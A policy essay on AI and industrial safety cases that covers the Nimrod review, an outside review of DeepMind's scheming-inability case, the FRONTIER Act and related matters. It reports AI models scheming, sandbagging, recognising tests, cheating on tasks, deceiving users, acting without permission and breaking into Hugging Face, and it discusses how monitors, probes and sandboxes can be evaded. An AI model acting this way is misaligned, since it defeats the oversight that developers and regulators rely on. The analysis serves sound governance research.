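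Fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during air-to-air refuelling and touched a hot pipe. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports the review's conclusion that design flaws from 1969, 1979 and 1989 all played a crucial part. The first was the pipe itself, which carried hot air between the engines. The second was an extra cooling system that used the hot air in flight, and the third was permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling. Each modification might have looked tolerable alone, but together they put hot metal where fuel could reach it. A reviewer who looked only at the latest change could easily have missed this. Australia's rules partly address this problem by requiring a new case when a series of proposed modifications would together significantly change the risk.

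The Ministry of Defence eventually commissioned a safety case for the whole aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, compiled it with the ministry's Nimrod project team, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

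BAE Systems had not finished dealing with about 70% of the hazards. It had left 40% "Open" and another 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The rest of the work contained many errors of fact and analysis.

Haddon-Cave found that at the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems presented the task as complete and did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The project team, which had assigned a fairly junior person to manage the task with too little supervision, signed the work off. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team then classified the outstanding risks itself and rated the fire risk from the hot pipe as tolerable.

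A facial review could have caught this, because anyone who turned to the list of hazards could have seen how many were marked "Open" or "Unclassified". Seeing that fuel could reach the pipe would have taken a substantive review by an engineer with expert knowledge, but even a facial review would have been a considerable improvement on what happened.

Almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But by the rule of thumb from the first section, 30 years without a particular kind of accident rule out only rates above about one accident every ten years for the whole fleet. The early years were also weaker evidence than the later ones, because the aircraft had changed since then. According to Risktec, there had also been earlier incidents that might have served as warnings.

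No rule made acceptance of the Nimrod safety case final. The ministry owned the aircraft, had paid for the safety case and could have sent it back at any point in the roughly 18 months between its completion and the fire. A stronger power to reopen it or a longer list of grounds for doing so would have made no difference, because nobody with authority thought there was a problem to look for.

The defence project team that accepted the Nimrod safety case was responsible for supporting the fleet and keeping it flying. The team had commissioned the case, depended on its author for technical knowledge and would have had to deal with the consequences of a bad result. HSE and NOPSEMA have no such interest in keeping a platform open. Nimrod is therefore weak evidence about how an independent regulator would behave, and stronger evidence about arrangements in which a customer, or a government department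 that wants to use the product, judges its safety. The ministry later set up a separate Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying.

QinetiQ's role is more worrying for plans to use private verifiers. It was the ministry's independent adviser, a separate company with plenty of aviation expertise, but its independence was no safeguard because it had not read the document it was advising on. Licensing rules that check a verifier's ownership and qualifications would not detect this failure.

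### A failure of practice or of the method?

Defenders of safety cases say that Nimrod shows only what happens when people prepare one badly. Their strongest support comes from Haddon-Cave himself, who concluded, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and that the aircraft would not have been lost. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, with more involvement from the people who operate the equipment. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would stop setting out to prove that everything was safe.

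In his later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, Cullen similarly described safety cases as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves" (quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*). The head of HSE's offshore division wrote in the foreword to its 2006 assessment principles that incident numbers had fallen as the management of offshore risks improved, and that he believed the 1992 regulations had played a significant part. But he was judging his own organisation's system, and the industry also changed its equipment and working methods after Piper Alpha, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the safety cases.

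Critics think the fault lies partly in the method. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that asking people to make the case that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, because they will look for evidence that supports that conclusion and overlook the rest. This describes the Nimrod safety case rather well. The defenders' reply that bad practice is to blame also becomes less convincing each time they use it, because if every failure is put down to bad practice, none can count against the method.

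The critics are probably right that safety cases tempt companies to select favourable evidence, but other kinds of submission do too. ReGen did not file all its trial data on the Menaflex, and a developer that submits a plain list of test results can be just as selective. A structured argument at least shows a sceptical reader where to look. The method's main weakness is that it depends on having such a reader, and a polished document can lead everyone to assume that someone else has already read it sceptically. QinetiQ's name on the Nimrod safety case probably had that effect.

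A regulator can make this harder by recording who read what. HSE's procedure already does this in part. Each specialist completes a guide for their topic and must record in it any issue that came down to a finely balanced decision, and the official who accepts the case must sign a declaration before doing so. Such a record would also help an AI regulator that later had to prove, as the NRC did, that the first reviewers had made a mistake of fact. If an acceptance lists the test records that reviewers opened, readers can tell which ones have not been checked.

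## DeepMind's safety case under outside review: how AI evidence can fail after acceptance

In April 2026 six outsiders published a review of the safety case that Google DeepMind had released in May 2025 for its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They read it much more carefully than the independent adviser on the Nimrod aircraft read that aircraft's safety case, which he endorsed without reading the reports behind it. No regulator had accepted DeepMind's case, so no rule about reopening applied to it. But a regulator that reopened an accepted AI safety case would have much the same task, and the review gives a fair idea of what the regulator might find.

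### What DeepMind argued

DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that conflict with its developer's. This is an inability argument, like the one sketched in the first section. DeepMind did not try to prove that the model had no such aims, because that would be much harder.

DeepMind first argued that a scheming model working inside the company would need two abilities, stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to evade the people and software monitoring it. DeepMind thought the model would need to match the most skilled humans at this, because ordinary oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company. Situational awareness is the ability to know and use facts about itself and its surroundings, such as how the company runs the model.

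DeepMind then ran five tests of the model's stealth and eleven of its situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model had to spot a chance to do something subversive, take it and remove the traces. In most of the awareness tests, it could not finish a task unless it realised that it had to change a configuration file. DeepMind concluded that the model lacked the abilities it would need.

If a scheming model needs both stealth and awareness, the safety case holds as long as the model lacks at least one of them. Suppose DeepMind was 90% sure that the model lacked stealth and 90% sure that it lacked awareness. If the two doubts were unrelated, DeepMind could be 99% sure that the model lacked at least one. But they are related, because a model could deliberately do badly on both sets of tests, a behavior researchers call sandbagging.

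DeepMind was unusually open about its safety case. It published the tests and listed several objections to its own argument. It said the case should also cover the model's immediate successors for about four months.

### How the outsiders reviewed it

The reviewers came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI and City St George's, University of London. According to Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues' *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), each reviewer spent about a day a week on the review for three months. That is roughly 600 hours in total, about half the figure Judge Pillard cited for a full medical device approval. Between them, the reviewers knew safety engineering, machine learning, AI testing and governance, though some had never worked on a safety case before.

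The outside reviewers had little access to DeepMind. The company clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft at the end. Otherwise the reviewers relied on published documents, and they do not report rerunning any tests.

Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody would just follow the group. The team then examined the case's scope and logic, modelled the system DeepMind might be using, and identified ways it could cause severe harm. Some members checked whether the papers DeepMind cited supported its claims, and others assessed the test results. Finally, the team wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case did not justify its conclusion. In these, the team set out to show that the system was unsafe. Leveson, whose criticism of safety cases was covered in the previous section, recommends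 this as a remedy for confirmation bias in the people who write them.

The reviewers used a method called Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped develop, so their praise for it is not entirely impartial. They also admit that they noticed many of the problems on first reading, before the structured analysis began. The members with more experience of AI and safety work noticed more of them.

### What they found

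DeepMind had not said how much damage counts as severe harm, and in an earlier paper had left that for society to decide. The reviewers chose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind's headline claim was that "AI model X in deployment Y" could not cause severe harm, with X and Y left unspecified, but its much narrower argument covered only harm through scheming. The case applied to "internal deployment", but DeepMind did not say whether this meant its own staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome.

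The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had relied on the case when deciding to release the model. The model card, a public summary of the model, cites the case, but in its safety framework DeepMind calls its approach to this kind of risk exploratory.

The reviewers then challenged the claim that a model would need exceptional stealth. That claim depends on the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled its evidence for that premise "threat modelling and examples", but offered only a short paragraph about its experience with employees. The reviewers cited two accidents in which staff made one bad change and the ordinary checks failed to stop it. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that placed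 over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

These examples are less decisive than the reviewers suggest. Knight Capital's losses were well below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, and nobody at either company was scheming. But a scheming model might be able to disguise an attack as this kind of mistake, which would take some stealth, though arguably much less than DeepMind assumed.

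The tests also gave weaker support than one would expect from their number. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on the configuration-file task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. Of the five stealth tests, they thought two gave useful support to DeepMind's claim and two gave weak evidence against it. In one of the two that counted against it, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time.

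DeepMind had mostly tested the language model on its own. The reviewers modelled a realistic deployment as a system of eleven components, including memory, tools, monitoring software and the people who assign and check the work. A system with memory could build up awareness over many sessions, even if the underlying language model showed little in a single test. It might also cause harm through a series of steps that each looked harmless.

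To weigh the test results, the reviewers compared how likely they would be if the model lacked an ability and if it had it. The comparison can be written as a ratio:

*R* = P(results | model lacks the ability) / P(results | model has the ability)

The higher the ratio, the more the results support the safety case. A ratio of 1 means they give no support either way. The reviewers did not publish numbers because they considered the probabilities too subjective. They judged the results moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly at the kinds of task DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

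### What a facial review would have missed

A competent reviewer doing only a facial review could have sent this case back quickly. Barrett and colleagues say that if they had been working closely with DeepMind, they might have done so and asked for the missing material before going further. But many of the problems came to light only because someone checked the reasoning or looked closely at the tests.

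| Gap | Would a facial review find it? | What a reviewer has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind does not define severe harm or the deployment | Yes | Read the main claim |
| DeepMind does not supply the "threat modelling and examples" | Probably | Look for the evidence named in the argument |
| The cited papers do not show how much awareness a scheming model needs | No | Read the cited papers |
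| Nine awareness tests repeat one task | No | Compare the test designs |
| The tests leave out memory, tools and monitors | Probably not | Work out how the company would use the model |
| Severe harm may not require exceptional stealth | No | Look for counterexamples |

Even these reviewers would have missed other faults, such as the lost connections in twelve of the 50 hacking tasks from the running example, because a published summary does not show them. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that developers let trusted reviewers run the tests independently and read representative records. If a developer cannot allow this, they want at least sample logs, examples of failures and evidence that the promised safeguards were in use. A developer that must keep something secret should say that it exists and what part it plays in the argument.

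They also want developers to name the exact version and use that a case covers, explain how they chose each pass mark, and state which changes would invalidate the case. They recommend listing the company as the author, rather than individual employees, so that criticism does not become personal. They also say reviewers should form their own view of the dangers before reading the developer's.

The reviewers judged the case by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a model, which is harsh if DeepMind meant the case as research. They also hold that a finished safety case should leave no objection unresolved, which probably no frontier developer could achieve today. They acknowledge that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

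DeepMind had already raised ten of the 20 objections in the reviewers' detailed list. Under a rule like the NRC's, a regulator that had accepted the case knowing about those ten could hardly claim later that it had made a mistake of fact about them. Several of the other ten are matters of judgment, such as whether the tests resemble real use closely enough. The regulator might well agree with the whole review and still have few grounds for reopening the case.

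The review also came too late to affect the decision it examined. The case was eleven months old when the reviewers published their review, and the four months that DeepMind had allowed for successors had long passed.

### Four ways the evidence can weaken after acceptance

A careful reviewer could have seen most of these gaps from the start. But evidence can also become unreliable after a careful reviewer has accepted it. Someone may discover that a dangerous model could have produced the same reassuring score, or the developer may change the model so that the score no longer applies to it.

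The simplest cause is a faulty test. In July 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks used to compare AI models, and found that some were faulty. Faults can raise or lower a score. If the scoring software rejects correct solutions, the model looks less capable than it is. A company advertising its model would want to correct that, but in an inability argument the error works in the developer's favour. Suppose the software rejects correct solutions to a quarter of the 50 hacking tasks. A model that can solve twelve of the 50 would score about nine, just inside the safety case's limit of fewer than ten. The regulator would have a good argument that it had made a mistake of fact, because the fault already existed when it accepted the case and nobody had considered it.

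A score can also depend on choices that are not faults. In June 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimated the length of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

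Treating a cheating attempt as a failure is the lenient choice in a safety case, because it makes the model look less capable. A regulator may also be especially interested in a model that breaks the rules to get a result. If a developer reported only the lower figure, a reviewer who looked only at the safety case itself could not know that the other figure was about 24 times as high. If the developer reported both and the regulator accepted the lower one, a later official who preferred the higher one would be changing the regulator's opinion.

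The third problem is that models may recognise when they are being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from acting covertly. After the training, OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly in 0.4% of tests, down from 13%. But the models' written reasoning often showed that they knew they were in a test. The models acted covertly less often when the researchers made them more aware of being tested, and more often when the researchers made them less aware. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

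Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a model that lacks a dangerous ability gets a low score 95% of the time, and a model that has it gets a low score only 5% of the time. A low score has a ratio *R* of 19, which is strong evidence of safety. Now suppose the regulator learns that dangerous models recognise the test half the time and always hold back when they do. They would get a low score 52.5% of the time, so the ratio would fall below two and the same score would be very weak evidence of safety.

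The last problem is that the model or its tools may change after testing. Barrett and colleagues note that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that DeepMind said its model lacked. Planning and situational awareness make a model more useful, but would also help it to scheme.

Even a model's immediate successor can behave worse. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the newer model was more deceptive about what it had done and too ready to go ahead without the user's permission. OpenAI found the problem by testing the new model, and might have missed it if it had relied on an allowance like DeepMind's for successor models. Some American bills would require developers to reassess a model after certain changes.

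### Can behavioural tests support the claims?

A regulator can deal with the first two problems by asking for better tests and fuller reports. The third is harder, and some researchers think no behavioural test can solve it. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out that a model which hides an aim during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. The ratio *R* for such a record is 1. Repeating the test does not help, because combining more such results still gives 1.

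Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, make the same point more formally. They are mainly concerned with systems that judge people, such as software that infers a job applicant's diligence, but their result is general. Let *o* stand for everything the tests record and *z* for the hidden trait. A theory of how the two are related gives the probability *q*(*z* | *o*) of each trait given the records. Together they have the joint probability

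*p*(*o*, *z*) = *p*(*o*) × *q*(*z* | *o*)

For any record, the probabilities *q* add up to 1 over all the possible traits, so adding the joint probabilities over those traits gives *p*(*o*) under every theory. One theory might be that every model with a clean record is harmless, and another that half of them have a hidden harmful trait. Both fit the records equally well, and a million more records of the same kind would not show which is right.

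A regulator can resolve this only with a different kind of evidence or a good reason to rule out one of the theories. DeepMind could have argued, for example, that Gemini was not aware enough to hide anything. But the evidence for that came from the awareness tests, and an aware model would have had a reason to do badly on them. Barrett and colleagues objected that DeepMind was assuming what it wanted to prove.

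Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests adequate for measuring bias and for showing that a model has a given ability, since a model that carries out a cyberattack in a test can carry one out. They object to using tests to show that something is absent, such as a hidden aim or a catastrophic ability. They surveyed 21 laws, frameworks and other governance documents and compared the access to a model that each seems to assume with the access outside testers can normally get. Testers can usually only observe a model's behaviour and read documents about it, but in Seth and Sankarapu's view California's SB 53 assumes evidence from inside the model.

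Seth and Sankarapu's title somewhat overstates what these laws demand. SB 53 does not require developers to prove that a model has no hidden aims. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish between satisfying a law and verifying the safety claim behind it, and they admit that their ratings involve some judgment. But their argument would fully apply if a regulator formally accepted a developer's claim that a model had no hidden aims on the basis of behavioural tests alone.

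They propose that laws limit the weight given to behavioural evidence, and that developers give testers access to the model's internal workings. One method they favour is the linear probe, a simple statistical test for signs of deception in the numbers a model computes while answering. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

Even a probe this accurate would produce many false alarms if deception were rare. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, then out of 100,000 responses the probe would correctly flag about 97 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 honest ones, so only about one flag in eleven would be right. Researchers also have to build a probe from known examples of deception, so it may miss a kind they did not include. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods are not yet mature enough to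 settle the question. A regulator would need access to the model itself to run a probe, so a power to demand documents would not be enough.

Feakins and colleagues would rather improve the safety case as a whole. They think AI developers rely too much on the tests they run at the end. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because they made careful decisions throughout its design to reduce the danger, and testing is only one of many checks on those decisions. An AI developer should likewise identify hazards before it trains a model and choose training methods with those hazards in mind.

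Feakins and colleagues make a similar point in reply to Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who argues that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They say that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that he is describing bad safety cases.

Barrett and colleagues partly agree with this approach. One of their counter-cases is that test scores alone can never justify deploying a system that could cause severe harm. A developer would also have to show that it controls changes to the model, that someone independent has checked the testing software, that commercial pressure cannot override safety decisions, and that its safety staff are competent.

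This broader evidence would have helped DeepMind, but it does not answer Seth and Sankarapu. Good engineering can make a hidden aim less likely before testing starts, but it doesn't show whether a particular model has one. It is also weaker evidence in AI than in aviation. Aircraft designers understand how each decision affects safety much better than AI developers understand how training shapes a model's aims. A developer would do better to admit that it cannot rule out hidden aims, and make the narrower claim that its barriers and monitoring would stop the model from acting on them. Reviewers can test that claim more directly, by having capable models try to get past the barriers.

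### OpenAI's plan for safety cases during training

OpenAI has moved in this direction since July 2026, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well) for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards on smaller runs.

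On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says a developer should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally amounting to safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes a model harder to understand and makes it harder to argue for its safety as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

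This brings the safety case forward from release to training, as Feakins and colleagues wanted. However, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company.

Several of the proposals concern the quality of the evidence. Developers should check training data by hand as well as with AI agents, and penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks. They should measure how often models recognise tests, and set limits that block further progress if recognition becomes too common. The software that grades a model during training should not have access to its step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise the model could learn to write reasoning that earns a higher grade, and monitors that read the reasoning would become less useful.

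OpenAI also recommends using partly trained models to attack the sandboxes, the isolated computer systems where training takes place, so that staff can find and close gaps. Monitoring software should watch for harmful actions as they happen, alert someone on call and pause the run automatically.

The proposal that matters most for reopening a case is to store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them, for instance in write-once storage. OpenAI wants this for investigating incidents, but it would serve a regulator equally well. If the developer in the running example had kept such records, an inspector could find the twelve lost connections years later and be confident that nobody had edited the file. The records would have to include faults in the test machine as well as what the model wrote.

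The blocking limits could be equally useful. If a developer writes down in advance how much test recognition it will tolerate, a regulator can later check whether the developer kept to that limit. The NRC had no such written standard to apply to the valves at Byron and Braidwood. The limit would be less useful if the developer could raise it whenever a model came close to it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Neither body is independent of OpenAI in the way that HSE is independent of an oil company. The blogger thezvi wrote that fully implementing the September proposal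 would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but was not sure it would be enough.

OpenAI can change these rules itself, and a regulator would have no automatic right to see the resulting transcripts. A law that made such a safety case a condition of training or release would need to specify how long the developer must keep the records and who outside the company may read them.

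## The Fable 5 suspension and the American bills on stopping a model

In June 2026 US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest model, Claude Fable 5, for 19 days. The government could stop the model, but its programme for testing frontier models was voluntary, so it could only ask to see the evidence. The FRONTIER Act, the most detailed bill introduced in Congress since then, would let officials see the largest developers' test records almost at will, but would let them halt a model only if it posed a risk of catastrophe.

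### Nineteen days without Fable

At the start of June, President Trump signed an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which set up a voluntary process for evaluating frontier models. Londoño (2026) points out in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* that the order contains a warning against reading it as a system of pre-release vetting or licensing.

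Anthropic then widened access to Fable 5 and to Mythos, a related model. The government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic said the ban was so hard to enforce that it had to shut the models down for everyone. According to the company's account in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, access stopped on 12 June, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access resumed the next day.

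Fable came back with tighter safeguards, which limit what it can do and switch users to weaker models more often. OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request, according to *What Should Be Done*, a Hyperdimensional essay from later that June.

### An assurance, but no acceptance

Anthropic says it had worked with government officials to test the model and that they had assured the company the model was safe. Londoño relays this account, which leaves out what the officials tested, how long they took and whether anyone wrote the assurance down.

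This does not amount to an acceptance. Nobody has described a safety submission, a set of criteria or a formal decision, and the executive order disclaimed any power to license. Anthropic negotiated privately with the White House instead of suing. If it had sued, it would have been in much the same position as the care provider in *Heckler*, which relied on an insurer's spoken advice and lost.

Even a formal acceptance might not have protected Anthropic. When an agency finds a model safe enough under one statute, the government normally keeps its powers under others, and export controls are a separate body of law. Londoño notes that nobody had previously suggested the government might use export controls this way. A developer that wants finality therefore needs a rule that binds the whole government, not just the agency that reviewed its evidence.

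### The security case and the missing standard

The public explanation for the controls was that another company had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. Londoño objects that the government relied on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert evaluation, and that the public learned of the jailbreak only from the press. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes FDA-style approval for AI. Yet he considers the June process worse than the FDA's, because the FDA must at least decide on technical grounds, under a procedure set by Congress.

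Hyperdimensional, whose author had earlier worked on AI strategy in Trump's White House, made the more basic criticism that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model released. Without a standard, officials would keep refusing because they could not tell when a model was safe enough. They also had little help in writing a standard. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's team for testing AI models, had reportedly spent much of this period under a stop-work order.

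The same essay accepts that the security concerns were legitimate, and the government's first actions can reasonably be defended. A jailbreak is serious if a model has dangerous abilities and only its safeguards keep users from them. Publishing the details would have helped others repeat it. An agency that hears of such a flaw may also need to act before its experts can write a report. The NRC can act first in an emergency, but it must document its reasons later. The government doesn't seem to have published its reasons in the Fable case, even after it lifted the controls and had less need for haste.

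The delay was probably expensive. Developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, according to Hyperdimensional. If that period lasts three months, Anthropic lost about a fifth of that time.

Londoño also fears that a government with such loosely defined powers will use them against companies it dislikes. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* notes that the administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that officials were worried about capable models in general, not only about one company. But without a published test, outsiders can't check whether officials treated the two companies alike.

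### What officials could see under the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July, three weeks after Fable returned. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires "very large" developers to hire an IVO, a private verifier licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but does not require the government to approve models. A developer is "very large" if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

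The verifier decides whether the developer keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines the level as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

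A favourable report from the verifier is the closest thing in the bill to an acceptance, but it is hardly final, because the verifier must report again within six months and may then reach the opposite conclusion. Australian offshore operators, by comparison, resubmit their safety cases every five years.

Several clauses in section 5 let officials or the verifier go back to the evidence sooner:

- **Access for the verifier (5(e)).** The developer must give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems, as far as its work reasonably requires. The developer may impose narrow security rules, but the verifier must report anything that materially limited its access.
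- **Access for officials (5(n)).** The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can obtain the unredacted report and its supporting materials on request. They don't have to give a reason.
- **Records (5(l)).** The developer and the verifier must keep the report and its supporting materials for at least five years.
- **Extra assessments (5(h)).** The Under Secretary can order a new assessment at any time if one is needed to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, to check on corrective actions or to follow a significant change in risk.
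- **Findings that no longer hold (5(i)).** If new information, new capabilities or a changed model leads the verifier to conclude that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, it must tell the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days.

The extra assessment is the broadest of these powers. The NRC needed a mistake of fact to use its compliance exception at Byron and Braidwood, and the FDA needed a substantial scientific issue to cancel its agreement with Amarin. Under section 5(h), the Under Secretary could reopen a finding simply to see whether someone else would get the same result.

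The clauses on records may not cover evidence that the verifier never opened. In the running example, the verifier might read the developer's report on the 50 hacking tasks but not the records that show the lost connections. The developer could then argue that those records are not "supporting materials", because the verifier's report did not rely on them, and that it therefore need not keep them or give them to officials under section 5(n). The Under Secretary could order a new assessment, in which the verifier could ask for the records, but the developer might have deleted them by then.

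The five-year period also starts when the assessment ends, so a developer could discard a model's early test records while the model is still in use. For a separate audit of whether the developer follows its own framework, the bill requires the developer to keep the report until five years after the model's deployment ends. The drafters could apply the same period to the test records and expressly include the raw results.

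The report must at least list the materials the verifier reviewed and the methods it used. An official could therefore see that nobody had opened the records of the 50 attempts, and could order an assessment before the developer deleted them.

Officials would see much less of smaller developers. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need only the annual audit, without an assessment by a verifier. Section 4(c)(5) entitles officials to a redacted copy of the audit report, and section 4(f)(2)(C) requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Read together, these clauses mean that the Under Secretary would get the full audit report, but the Attorney General might not. Neither clause entitles officials to the records behind the report.

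### The verifier's reasons to speak up or keep quiet

Much depends on whether verifiers will admit that an earlier finding was wrong. The bill gives them a strong reason to report danger, because the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified fail to keep risk acceptable. The only exception is when the verifier identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the failure arose because the developer did not carry it out.

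That exception does not apply if the verifier's own assessment was deficient. A verifier that learns of a new danger is therefore better off reporting it at once, but one that discovers it overlooked the twelve lost connections may lose its licence by admitting the mistake. The Under Secretary could avoid this problem by asking a different verifier to reproduce the result, which section 5(h) seems to allow but does not require. A milder penalty for verifiers that promptly report their own mistakes would also help.

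People harmed by a model would have little means of holding its verifier to account. Section 5(q) makes a licensed verifier immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it assessed. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the injured person must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost only money, even a billion dollars, could not sue the verifier. An injured person who sued could not demand documents until the verifier had had a chance to seek dismissal and the court had ruled on any such request.

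The immunity covers verifiers but not the developer, and there is a practical argument for it. Few organisations would verify a frontier model if one mistake could cost them billions, and those that did might find it hard to buy insurance. But carelessness like QinetiQ's over the Nimrod would probably be hard to prove as wilful misconduct. With lawsuits mostly ruled out, the threat to a verifier's licence has to be the main deterrent, and it is effective only if the Under Secretary checks what verifiers actually read.

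### When the Commerce Secretary could stop a model

Suppose a new assessment finds that the model really solves 14 of the 50 tasks, when the developer's limit is fewer than ten. The verifier sends a supplemental report to the developer and the Under Secretary. Within seven days, the developer must tell the verifier in writing what it has done or intends to do. The verifier gives an opinion on this response within another seven days, and the Under Secretary must have both by day 21. The developer can keep selling the model throughout.

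Section 5 does not expressly require the developer to follow the verifier's recommendations. The developer faces penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, failing to file a response or misrepresenting what it has done. The Under Secretary must also write rules that cover "circumstances mandating corrective action". These might create a duty to act on the recommendations, but the phrase appears among the rules for licensing verifiers. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

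The developer's own framework might provide one. Under section 4, a large developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes, and the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce that duty. If the developer promises in its framework not to deploy a model that solves ten or more tasks, the court could hold it to that promise. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as the framework still meets the Under Secretary's minimum requirements and the developer publishes a justification for any major change within 30 days.

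To stop the model directly, the government would have to use section 8, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the evidence. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days.

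The developer then has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and issue a decision within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. If the developer waits until the tenth day to ask, it may not get a decision until the fortieth, which leaves the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts.

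A final order needs a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but must make a new finding based on current facts each time. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The model stays suspended during the lawsuit unless the court decides otherwise.

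These provisions put the burden of proof on the government, whereas a safety case puts it on the developer. A score of 14 shows that the developer's argument for safety has failed, but not that the model is likely to contribute to more than 50 deaths. The Secretary may therefore lack sufficient evidence that the model is dangerous, in which case it would stay on the market under the bill. In the same situation, a British offshore installation would have to stop operating, because regulation 26 lets HSE act when the proposed safety measures are insufficient.

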